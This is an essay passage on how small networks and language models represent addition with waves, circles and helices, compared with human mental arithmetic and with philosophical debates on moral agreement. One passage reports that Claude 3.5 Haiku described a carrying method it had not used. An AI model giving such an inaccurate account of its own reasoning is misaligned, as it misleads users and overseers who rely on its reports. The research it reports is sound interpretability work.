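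In their account, a unit then develops a dominant frequency only if its starting weights let that frequency grow faster than weight decay shrinks it. In their experiments, most units shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were each close to a single frequency. They also used the method to predict which frequencies a network would learn for XOR, and found them in experiments. The derivation assumes small starting weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero, which ReLU is not.

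Neither theory shows that every unit must settle on one frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) studied a network with one ReLU unit, no weight decay and a prime modulus of at least 5. Suppose the unit initially responds only to 0 + 0, and its output weights count against the correct answer, 0. This response increases the loss, so training reduces it. Once it reaches zero, the unit is inactive for every pair, and training can no longer change it. Its input weights are left with a spike at 0, which contains every frequency in equal amounts. An appendix that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana revised adds a case in which the unit stays active but memorises a single entry.

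Both outcomes have a positive probability under random starting weights, so neither requires a perfectly chosen start. But one unit could never learn the whole addition table, and Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires a much wider network. In a wide network, an inactive unit adds nothing to the logits, and other units can compute the answer. Memana's result therefore refutes the claim that training forces every unit into a single frequency, but not the finding that wide networks usually rely on single-frequency units. It also doesn't cover activation functions that are never exactly zero.

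### Same answers from different learning rules

Sager and colleagues tested whether the algorithm a network learns depends on the learning rule, and reported that it doesn't. Their networks generalised under 13 rules. Nine of these were backpropagation with different optimisers, including the widely used Adam. Another, deep feedback control, adjusts a network's activity towards the right answer and trains each layer on the resulting difference.

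The rules did change how many units took part. Under the standard rule, backpropagation with Adam, some units receive a much weaker learning signal than others, too weak to counter weight decay, so their weights shrink. Sager and colleagues changed the rule so that every unit in the first layer received an equally strong signal. By their measure of how evenly the outgoing weights are spread, the number of units in effective use rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Switching an already trained network to the new rule also spread its calculation across more units, while accuracy stayed above 98 per cent.

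The two kinds of network performed differently when the researchers damaged or retrained them:

| | Standard rule | Equal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Units removable, least important first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

A network trained from scratch needed 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, so learning addition first helped only the network with spare units. The network with equal signals lost less performance when the researchers deleted units at random.

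Sager and colleagues compared algorithms using distance irrelevance, which is low in a pizza network. It was between 0.976 and 0.990 for the three training rules in their main comparison, and above 0.97 for the other rules. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula barely improved the fit to the logits. The logits of two networks trained under different rules were about as similar as those of two trained under the same rule from different random starts.

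This is good evidence that the networks didn't learn the pizza algorithm, but weaker evidence that they learned the clock. The clock formula accounted for only 57 per cent of the variation in the logits under the standard rule and 42 per cent with equal signals, although it reached 90 per cent with deep feedback control. The architecture may also explain much of the result. These networks had no attention and gave the two inputs separate weights, which is similar to placing two embeddings end to end. Zhong and colleagues' networks with embeddings joined this way also had very high distance irrelevance without quite matching the clock. Sager and colleagues ran these checks on only one architecture, where the learning rule made little difference. It might matter more in a network that could learn either algorithm, where Zhong and colleagues found that the attention rate and width mattered.

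### How much of the agreement comes from the answers

The main networks in He and colleagues' study were trained on every answer in the table, so successful training is enough to explain why they agree on the sums. When networks have to work out unseen sums, the training answers and the training method both matter. Gu and colleagues' networks no longer generalised when addition was replaced with irregular tables, even though the training method stayed the same. Wang and colleagues kept the table but removed weight decay, and their networks also stopped generalising. The answers contain a pattern that a network can extend, and the shared pressures of training make it likely to extend that pattern instead of one of the countless alternatives.

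The networks share the use of waves partly because of the task and partly because their weights are limited. Waves suit addition because each row of the addition table is the row above it shifted by one place. A lookup table would give the same answers, but limits on the weights make networks less likely to learn one. The random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses, so the frequencies mostly differ between networks. Whether the logits follow the clock or the pizza algorithm depends largely on the architecture.

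All 13 of Sager and colleagues' successful training rules use the gradient of the loss or a signal derived from it. Twelve apply weight decay, and the other fixes the size of each unit's incoming weights. Their networks also learned from the same correct sums. These similarities limit what agreement among the networks can show about other kinds of learner, including those that might converge on moral truths.

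## Everyday addition in language models and in people

The networks described so far learned addition on a circle and almost nothing else. Large language models learn ordinary addition from text that is mostly about other things, and people learn it by counting on their fingers, being taught and practicing. Comparing these learners helps show whether waves and circles matter outside small networks and whether the clock algorithm is as unlike human methods as it first appears.

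### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines three language models with six to eight billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three represent each number below 100 as a single symbol. On the 10,000 sums of two such numbers, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98 per cent.

A helix is the shape of a coiled spring, which goes round a circle while moving along a line. In this account, the models place numbers on a generalised helix with one line and four circles. A number's position on the line rises with its size. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is how far one counts before returning to the starting point. Each number therefore has nine coordinates, one for the line and a cosine and a sine for each circle.

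To add two numbers, a model would add their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What the angle means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circles with shorter periods widen the margins, as extra frequencies do in the small networks. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100 but 36° apart on the one with period 10. The numbers 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so the model needs the line to distinguish them.

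To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took pairs of sums that differed in their first number, such as 36 + 59 and 12 + 59. While the model processed the second sum, they replaced its internal values for the 12 with those for the 36 and measured how far the logit for 95 rose. At the layer where the effect was largest, this raised the logit for the first sum's answer by 8.34 on average. Values calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, values from the circles without the line by 6.83, and values from a polynomial fit by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. On three other tasks, including whole-number division, a general-purpose summary of the model's internal values worked better than the helix, which suggests that these models also represent numbers in other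 ways.

In GPT-J, attention first copies the helices of the two numbers to the position where the model produces its answer. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into logits. About 1 per cent of the model's units are enough to get 80 per cent of the sums right. Replacing the inputs to these units with formulas made of the same waves preserved roughly three-quarters of that performance.

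Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one and only conjecture that it uses the angle-addition identities. Nanda and colleagues' analysis had the same gap. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. There is therefore strong evidence that these models add with waves, but weaker evidence that they combine the waves as the clock algorithm does.

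### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. They found no single procedure for arithmetic. In their view, the models combine many heuristics, simple rules that each cover only some sums.

One example is 226 − 68. A unit in layer 24 of the smaller Llama model is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other units respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each unit raises the logit of the right answer, 158, only slightly, but so many of them raise it that 158 ends up with the highest logit.

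The researchers listed possible rules and compared the sums that most activated each unit with the sums that each rule covers. If the overlap was above 60 per cent, they counted the unit as following the rule. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation followed at least one rule. They then deleted all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the sums covered by the rule, and by less on other sums. In Pythia, deleting 25 units per layer that applied to a particular sum brought accuracy close to zero.

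They also compared 50 sums that the smaller Llama model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more applicable rules on average, so a shortage of rules didn't explain the errors. On those sums, the units gave the right answer slightly less total support.

A model that relies on such rules should have trouble with unfamiliar notation. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) cites experiments in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when new symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A. This is evidence that the models had not learned a rule they could apply to any numerals. But it doesn't favour heuristics over the helix, because a model that has learned where to place the symbol 36 on its circles would have no learned position for a new symbol.

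The two accounts also overlap. A unit that responds to results ending in 5 follows a rule in one account and carries a wave with period 10 in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. As with the clock and the pizza, the disagreement is partly about the level of description. The mechanism looks like a collection of rules when we examine single units, and like rotation when we examine what groups of units produce together.

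### The same units for sums, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* connects the two levels in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes the ordinary sum, 14, and then converts it to February. The researchers showed this by copying internal representations from one question to another. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Across all the questions about months, this second test never produced a month, and in more than 60 per cent of cases it produced either the expected sum or a number 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The larger number might appear because, on the helix account, 14 and 114 share the same position on every circle.

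The model can add correctly and still get the month wrong. For questions it answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the researchers found the correct ordinary sum inside the model in 63 per cent of their tests. The error evidently occurred when the model converted the sum to a month.

Much of the adding happens in layer 18. The researchers searched that layer for units whose output goes mainly to the part of the model's internal state that holds the result. They found 28 for ordinary addition, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. The same method picked out 16 units for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Deleting the 28 units cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while deleting all the other units in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. Earlier layers bring the two numbers together, and later layers convert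 the result in a way the researchers did not work out.

The units form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the units with period 5 jointly point to 2 on their circle, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. When the researchers deleted only the two units that handle whether the result is odd or even, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer. Each unit alone could be mistaken for one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but together the units compute an angle.

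When Llama answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 units multiply a quantity that depends on one number by a quantity that depends on the other. Llama's layers have this kind of multiplication built in. The clock algorithm needs such products, but their presence doesn't prove that the units follow the angle-addition identities.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models reuse the same units when a calculation is presented in a different format. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of units that mattered in all three formats. Sometimes a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another. Copying the activity of the shared units from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97 per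 cent of errors in addition and subtraction. The units therefore carry enough information to correct the answer, but that information could be the finished result, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the model calculates. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found similar reuse in a small transformer trained on modular addition with letters standing for some of the numbers. The network first looked up the value of each letter and then added the values with the same units it used for plain numbers.

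Yan looked for signs of the school method, in which we add column by column and carry. He trained simple classifiers to read information from each layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. By layer 19, they could detect almost perfectly whether each column involved a carry, but by then they could also read the sum itself. The carry may therefore be a by-product of representing the two numbers and their sum. The separate digits of the result became reliably readable only after about layer 28, whereas on paper we work out the digits first to get the sum.

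Carrying is harder for a model that has to write an answer from left to right, because the first digit can depend on the last column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, report that language models look only one digit ahead. This is enough for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 in the tens column guarantees a carry into the hundreds. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units column, which the model doesn't use when it writes the hundreds digit. The shortcut works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more than two, where carries are more complicated.

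### Two paths to 95

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which describes in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company, adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation built from features, which are patterns of activity that people can label, and traced which features influenced the answer.

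The model used two paths in parallel. One dealt with rough size, where features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for results near 92. The other dealt with last digits, where a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for results ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last-digit path resembles a memorised addition table, with an entry for 6 and 9. The same entry was active in texts with no explicit sum, such as lists of references where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The school method adds the last digits to get 15 and carries the 1 to the tens column. Neither path carries a 1, and the tens digit comes from the estimate of the whole sum.

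When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described using the school method, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of producing the answers.

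The case depends on how closely the approximation matches the real model, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the trace is right, the model's explanation was a false report of what it had done. That doesn't make it a lie, because the model gave the explanation in answer to a second question, and nothing in the experiment shows that it could have described the two paths.

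The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use findings like these to argue that we can't safely judge a language model's understanding by its explanations, because its answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A model's stated reasons for a moral verdict could likewise differ from whatever produced the verdict. With people, we usually assume that someone who explains a subject well can also apply it, and that someone who can't explain it doesn't understand it. Queloz and Beckmann consider the objection that human minds are divided too, but reply that people's abilities occur together reliably enough for these assumptions to work in practice. Studies of mental arithmetic suggest that the assumptions work less well for people than one might expect.

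### How people add

Psychologists have mostly studied mental addition by timing people and asking them what they did. Groen and Parkman (1972), in *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition*, found that the time first-graders took to add two single digits rose by about 0.4 seconds for each unit in the smaller digit. We would expect this if children start from the larger number and count up, solving 5 + 3 as "six, seven, eight". For adults, the increase was only about 0.02 seconds per unit, too little for silent counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults nearly always remember the answer and occasionally fall back on counting.

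Averages like these can hide a mixture of methods. Siegler (1987), in *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*, gave addition problems to children from kindergarten to second grade and asked after each one how they had solved it. The size of the smaller number accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in their average times, which seemed to confirm that they counted on. But the children reported counting on in only 36 per cent of trials. In the others, they remembered the answer, counted both numbers from one, split a number into easier parts or guessed. Their times supported these reports. The smaller number accounted for 86 per cent of the variation on trials where they reported counting on, but less than 40 per cent for each of the other methods.

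Adults also use several methods. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996), in *Selection of Procedures in Mental Addition*, asked adults how they had added pairs of single-digit numbers. The adults reported recalling the answer in roughly 70 per cent of trials and using other procedures in the rest, such as counting on or turning 8 + 7 into 8 + 2 + 5. These procedures were more common when the sum was above 10, which largely explained why adults take longer over bigger sums. In earlier models, adults always recalled the answer and took longer over bigger sums because those answers were harder to recall.

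People have more ways to add two-digit numbers. To add 36 and 59, one person might add 30 and 50, then 6 and 9, and combine the results. Another might add 50 to 36 and then add 9. A third might notice that 59 is almost 60 and work out 36 + 60 − 1. All three reach 95, and the same person may use different methods on different days.

People trained in mental abacus picture a Japanese-style abacus, in which each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one, and move the imaginary beads. To add 59 to 36, they first add 5 in the tens column, which gives 86. The units column has no room for another 9, so they take 1 away from the units and add 1 to the tens, which gives 95 without their needing to work out that 6 + 9 is 15.

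*Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (Frank and Barner, 2012) studied children in India who had learned to calculate by picturing an abacus. The results suggest that the children store the abacus in visual memory as a short series of columns. Doing a verbal task at the same time disrupted their calculations relatively little, but it clearly disrupted the calculations of people who had not learned the technique. Two people can therefore reach the same answer using different mental resources.

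Ordinary children can learn mental abacus. Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, followed 204 children in India, aged five to seven at the start, through a three-year randomised trial. Children who learned mental abacus did better at arithmetic than those who had other mathematics lessons. The training did not change their basic cognitive abilities, but children who began with better spatial memory benefited more.

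People also take shortcuts that resemble the rules in language models. Krueger and Hallford (1984), in *Why 2 + 2 = 5 Looks So Wrong*, found that adults reject a wrong sum faster when it is odd but should be even, or vice versa. Someone who knows that two even numbers can't add up to an odd one doesn't have to finish the calculation. Llama's two odd-even units supply the same information, but they help produce an answer rather than check one.

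People don't always report their methods accurately either. In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, where the answer is the first number. Nearly 90 per cent of the children began answering too quickly to have done the calculation, yet still said they had added and subtracted. They reported the shortcut only later. Like Claude, they described a standard method they had not used. But the children soon noticed what they were doing, and in Siegler's earlier study most reports fitted the timings.

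### Is the clock algorithm natural?

The clock algorithm uses trigonometry to add whole numbers, which may seem alien. In an online forum discussion of Nanda and colleagues' network, one contributor argued that waves are the mathematically natural choice for addition modulo 113. The argument starts from the fact that the network receives each number as a bare symbol, which we can write as a row of 113 entries with a 1 in the number's own place and 0 everywhere else. Adding 6 moves the 1 six places along the row, wrapping around to the beginning if it passes the end.

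Combining two such rows to get the row for their sum is called convolution. Each entry of the result depends on every entry in both rows, but if we rewrite the rows as waves, we can just multiply the two values at each frequency. This rewriting, the Fourier transform, is essentially the only change of coordinates that simplifies every convolution this way. Waves are therefore a good choice for a system built from weighted sums, no matter who or what designed it.

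Another contributor objected that it is easy to call an algorithm obvious once someone has found it, and that predicting it would have been more impressive. The argument would also apply to ordinary addition, which is a convolution too, but a network could learn each number's size and add the sizes without using waves. Language models seem to do some of both, since the helix has a line as well as circles. The circles' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 reflect the decimal system that people use in the training text rather than anything in addition itself.

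The argument also doesn't settle whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because both use waves. It does explain why people teach modular arithmetic with a clock face. The network's method is similar to the classroom one, except that it uses several hands that turn at different speeds.

### Where the methods differ

The clearest difference is that someone adding 36 and 59 in their head usually works in steps, finding one partial result and holding it in memory to find the next. The language models in the studies above, which answered without written working, estimated the size of the sum and worked out its remainders largely in parallel. A model that writes out the columns before it answers can follow the same steps as a pupil working on paper, even if it uses a different internal method to add two digits.

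Some of the difference comes from notation. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the school method splits numbers into digits, while the models they studied receive 226 as one symbol. They think models that receive one digit at a time might work differently. Yan cites a study in which even a two-layer transformer learned to add column by column and carry. People who learn column addition can also apply it, slowly, to invented numerals once they know what each one stands for. The models in the experiments Yan cites did badly at this.

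People and language models are alike in other respects. Both rely on memorised facts about single digits, and both combine exact and approximate information. People also use several methods, so there is no single one to compare with the model's. Counting on differs from moving imaginary beads as much as either differs from adding angles. People can even add by turning a dial, which is closer to the clock algorithm than Llama's method for months and hours is.

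## Agreeing on moral judgments without agreeing on moral reasoning

Two people who both get 95 for 36 + 59 agree about the sum, however differently they worked it out. Moral agreement is harder to define, because people who agree that an act was wrong often argue about why. Suppose a doctor tells a dying patient that he will recover, and two of her colleagues think she did wrong. One believes the patient had a right to know, while the other believes that lies like this make patients stop trusting doctors.

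A moral judgment is a verdict on a case, such as that a doctor was wrong to lie to a patient. Moral reasoning can mean either the process by which someone reached a verdict or the justification they offer for it, and the two can differ. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people mostly reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, a colleague who condemns the lie by citing the patient's right to know may have disapproved of it before thinking of that right.

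A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right or wrong, and why. Two theories are extensionally equivalent if they imply the same verdict on every possible act, like two networks that compute the same function. Philosophers disagree about whether two such theories can still differ in any important way.

### Turning a rule into a ranking

Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome. In the simplest version, an act is right if no alternative would have had a better outcome. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism adds that the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure, after subtracting pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* lists implications of this view that few people accept, such as that we may kill an innocent person if this produces slightly more pleasure overall.

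Non-consequentialists avoid such verdicts by holding that some acts can be wrong even when they have the best outcome. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier pointed out that a consequentialist could match non-consequentialists' verdicts by ranking outcomes differently. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist counts a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome. Dreier called this consequentializing, as Baumann (2025) recounts in *Going Algorithmic*. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argued that this works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

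Take the rule that you must not break a promise even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can keep his promise, in which case Bert and Carl will break theirs, or break it, in which case they will keep theirs. Everything else is the same either way, including the amount of pleasure. The rule requires Abe to keep his promise, and it would require the same of Bert if he were in Abe's place. Here are four ways to rank the outcomes:

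| What counts against an outcome | Abe keeps his promise | Abe breaks his promise | What Abe should do | What Bert should do in Abe's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pain and lost pleasure | 0 | 0 | Either | Either |
| Each broken promise, 1 point | −2 | −1 | Break it | Break it |
| Abe's broken promises, 3 points; anyone else's, 1 point | −2 | −3 | Keep it | Break it |
| One's own broken promises, 3 points; anyone else's, 1 point | −2 | −3 | Keep it | Keep it |

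Bentham's ranking can't distinguish the two outcomes. Counting broken promises gives the wrong verdict, because two are worse than one. Giving Abe's promises extra weight fixes his case but not Bert's, since Bert would lose four points by keeping his promise and only one by breaking it. The solution is to give each person a separate ranking, in which their own broken promises count for more. The outcome in which Abe keeps his promise is then best relative to Abe. This doesn't mean the outcome is best for him, since he may gain nothing by keeping his promise.

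Even this ranking matches the rule only when few other people's promises are at stake. If Abe could prevent four people from breaking their promises by breaking his own, he would lose four points by keeping it and three by breaking it. To match an absolute rule, the ranking must count his own broken promise as worse than any number of other people's. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) describes a similar treatment of lying, in which each person assigns infinite negative value to their own lies.

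Another problem arises if Abe can avoid breaking two promises next week by breaking one today. Breaking today's promise is better on the table's last ranking, since he loses three points instead of six, but many non-consequentialists would say that he must keep it. Consequentializers therefore let the ranking depend on the time as well as the person.

We can avoid all this adjustment by ranking the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. The verdicts then match because we used them to make the ranking. But we can't learn anything new about right and wrong from a ranking made this way. Portmore, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, wants a ranking that people could accept on other grounds. He suggests that Abe should care more about his own promises because he has a special responsibility for his own actions.

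The method may not work for every theory. Brown, in *Consequentialize This*, considers theories that allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong. If a consequentialist ranks the outcomes of three options from best to worst, at least one outcome has nothing above it, so the consequentialist has to permit the option that leads to it. A circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, would make all three options wrong, but Brown denies that consequentialists can use one. Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway.

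### Why breaking the promise is wrong

Suppose a consequentialist manages to match a non-consequentialist's verdict on every act. The two still seem to disagree about Abe. The consequentialist thinks it would be wrong for him to break his promise because the outcome would rank lower. The non-consequentialist might say it would be wrong because of what he owes to the person he made it to. In an early version of this objection, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if a broken promise is bad, that is only because breaking promises is wrong, so the badness can't explain the wrongness.

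Christopher Howard supports the objection with a case where the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. A non-consequentialist can say that killing the sixth is wrong because you owe that person respect. Howard thinks a consequentializer has to appeal to your preference for keeping your own hands clean, which seems self-indulgent. Portmore replies that this preference can rest on respect for the victim. His explanation is better, but much of its appeal comes from the non-consequentialist one.

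Some philosophers have concluded that consequentialism encompasses every other moral theory. Jennie Louise wrote in 2004 that we are all now under "the consequentialist umbrella". Baumann answers with an analogy from Brown. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue, they haven't done the job by building a blue copy next door. Similarly, making a consequentialist copy of a theory doesn't change the original.

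The copying also works in the other direction. Benjamin Sachs suggested turning each of a consequentialist's verdicts into a command, such as "Don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan had dismissed a similar procedure as producing a shopping list, but the list gives the same verdicts. Portmore showed how a Kantian could also explain them. The Kantian could accept all of a utilitarian's verdicts and claim that we treat people as ends in themselves only if we maximise total utility, giving everyone's interests equal weight. So if copying verdicts made everyone a consequentialist, it would also make everyone a Kantian.

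Dreier thinks that two moral theories that give the same verdict on every act do not really disagree. In his view, they are the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He argues that our idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to diverge from our idea of what to choose. So when a consequentialist says that the outcome in which Abe keeps his promise is better relative to Abe, this adds nothing to the verdict that Abe should keep it.

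But people do seem to have views about outcomes that are independent of their verdicts. Suppose a stranger can rescue only one of two groups from drowning. A mother may hope he saves the smaller group, which includes her daughter, and still think he ought to save the larger one. Dreier could answer that her hope reflects what she ought to do if the choice were hers, so the case isn't decisive.

An example from arithmetic is more of a problem for him. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, compares the phrases "the only even prime number" and "the positive square root of 4". Both necessarily apply to the number 2 and to nothing else, but being the only even prime is not the same as being the square root of 4. Two explanations of wrongness could likewise apply to all the same acts and still differ. Parfit allows that, in a looser sense, the two phrases refer to one property. As with the clock and pizza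 algorithms, the dispute is partly about how finely to distinguish things.

### Climbing the same mountain

Consequentializers start with a theory's verdicts and build another theory to match. Derek Parfit tried to show that rival theories would come to agree once their defenders had improved them. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compared three traditions:

- Kantians hold that we should act on principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.
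- Contractualists, such as T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject.
- Rule consequentialists hold that we should follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and contractualism support the same principles, and he described their defenders as climbing the same mountain on different sides.

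*Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) outlines Parfit's argument for convergence between moral theories. Parfit holds that everyone has reasons to want what is best from an impartial point of view, and that no one has decisively stronger reasons against it. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that would make things go best. Parfit argues that no other principles pass this test, so Kantians should accept the same principles as rule consequentialists. He adds that these are probably also the principles that no one could reasonably reject, in which case contractualists should accept them too.

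Parfit had to revise two of the theories to get this result. Kant's test concerned the policy, or maxim, on which a person acts. Parfit imagines an egoist whose policy is always to do what is best for himself, and who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. The policy is bad, but the rescue isn't wrong, so Parfit dropped the part of the test that applies to such policies.

Parfit also rejects Scanlon's claim that people can't object to a principle on the ground that it burdens more people. Suppose that doctors can give one person 20 more years of life or give a thousand people five more years each. Under Scanlon's original view, each of the thousand can complain only about losing five years, which is less than the one person would lose. Parfit argues that they can object together to losing 5,000 years.

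Critics have questioned whether the revised theories still represent their traditions. Morgan (2009), responding to a draft of the book, argued that Parfit significantly misrepresents Kant. Ridge (2009), in *Climb every mountain?*, thought that Parfit had misunderstood how rule consequentialism should work. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* objects that Parfit's argument relies on views about reasons that Kantians reject. His argument may show that a principle Kantians don't hold would lead to rule consequentialism if they accepted assumptions they don't share, but this falls far short of showing that the two sides had no deep disagreement.

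Parfit replied that he never meant to include every Kantian view, and he compared his changes to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers. This is a fair defence of the revised theory, but a weaker defence of the claim that Kantians and consequentialists were on the same mountain all along, because the agreement comes partly from his changes.

Baumann objects that even if the argument succeeds, the three theories would agree on which acts are wrong but give incompatible explanations of why. He compares them to the systems of Copernicus and Ptolemy, which for a time fitted the same astronomical observations. He argues that if the verdicts give us no reason to prefer one explanation, we shouldn't consider any of them true, and that the agreement therefore supports moral truth less than Parfit hoped. But doubt about the explanations needn't extend to the verdicts. If all three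 theories forbid torturing people for fun, and one of them is correct, then it is wrong to do so, whichever theory that is.

### Agreement among citizens

Citizens who disagree about what makes acts wrong still have to live under the same laws. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls assumed that people in a free society will always hold different religious and moral outlooks. He hoped they could still form an overlapping consensus, in which everyone supports the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own outlook. For example, a religious believer might support freedom of worship because forced faith has no value, while a follower of John Stuart Mill might support it because people develop better when they choose how to live.

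Rawls distinguished this consensus from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other only because neither side was strong enough to win, and either might have ended the arrangement if it had become stronger. In an overlapping consensus, each group has moral reasons to tolerate the others, and it keeps those reasons when it grows stronger. The two arrangements might support the same laws for years, so someone who looked only at verdicts couldn't tell which one was likely to last.

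The citizens in Rawls's account also agree on much of their political reasoning, not just on verdicts, and disagree mainly about its deeper foundations. They regard one another as free and equal, and they are supposed to defend their positions on basic constitutional questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. Parfit's three theories are meant to yield the same complete set of moral principles, whereas an overlapping consensus covers only a society's basic institutions and doesn't require anyone to revise Kant or Scanlon.

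The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who can't agree on a principle can often agree on what to do in a particular case. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because the species might one day provide a medicine. They can support the same law without settling which of them is right. Judges on the same court often do something similar when they sign a ruling with a narrow justification.

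In 1974, the US Congress set up a commission to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Albert Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Stephen Toulmin worked for it. They recalled in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the members mostly agreed when they discussed particular kinds of research, but disagreed when they tried to explain their conclusions in terms of general principles.

Sunstein thinks such agreements let people with limited time settle disputes without declaring anyone's deepest beliefs mistaken. He also admits that a court deciding one case at a time may treat similar people differently without noticing, and that an agreement can be unjust even if everyone involved accepts it. And because the agreement covers only a few cases, the people who reached it may disagree about the next one.

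### New cases and explanations

The doctor's two colleagues may well disagree about the next case. Suppose a woman with dementia keeps asking where her husband is. He died years ago, and each time someone tells her, she grieves as if for the first time. The colleague who believes in a right to know has a reason to keep telling her. The colleague who worries about trust may see less harm in saying that he is out, since she won't remember the lie. To predict their answers, we need to know their reasons as well as their earlier verdicts.

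This can't happen with theories that are extensionally equivalent, because they agree on every possible case. But people who hold such theories may still respond differently if they change their minds about something else. In the encyclopedia's example, a believer thinks that acts are right because God wills them and that God wills the greatest happiness, so he agrees with a utilitarian about every act. If the believer decided that God wills us to torture children for fun, he would have to say that doing so was right, but the utilitarian wouldn't, because his view of torture doesn't depend on what God wills.

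Reasons also matter to the people a decision affects. A patient who learns that his doctor lied to him can ask why. If she says she wanted to spare him distress, he can answer that he would have coped, or that it wasn't her choice to make. If she can only repeat that the lie was right, he has no argument to respond to. Similarly, courts usually publish their reasoning so that the losing side can appeal against it.

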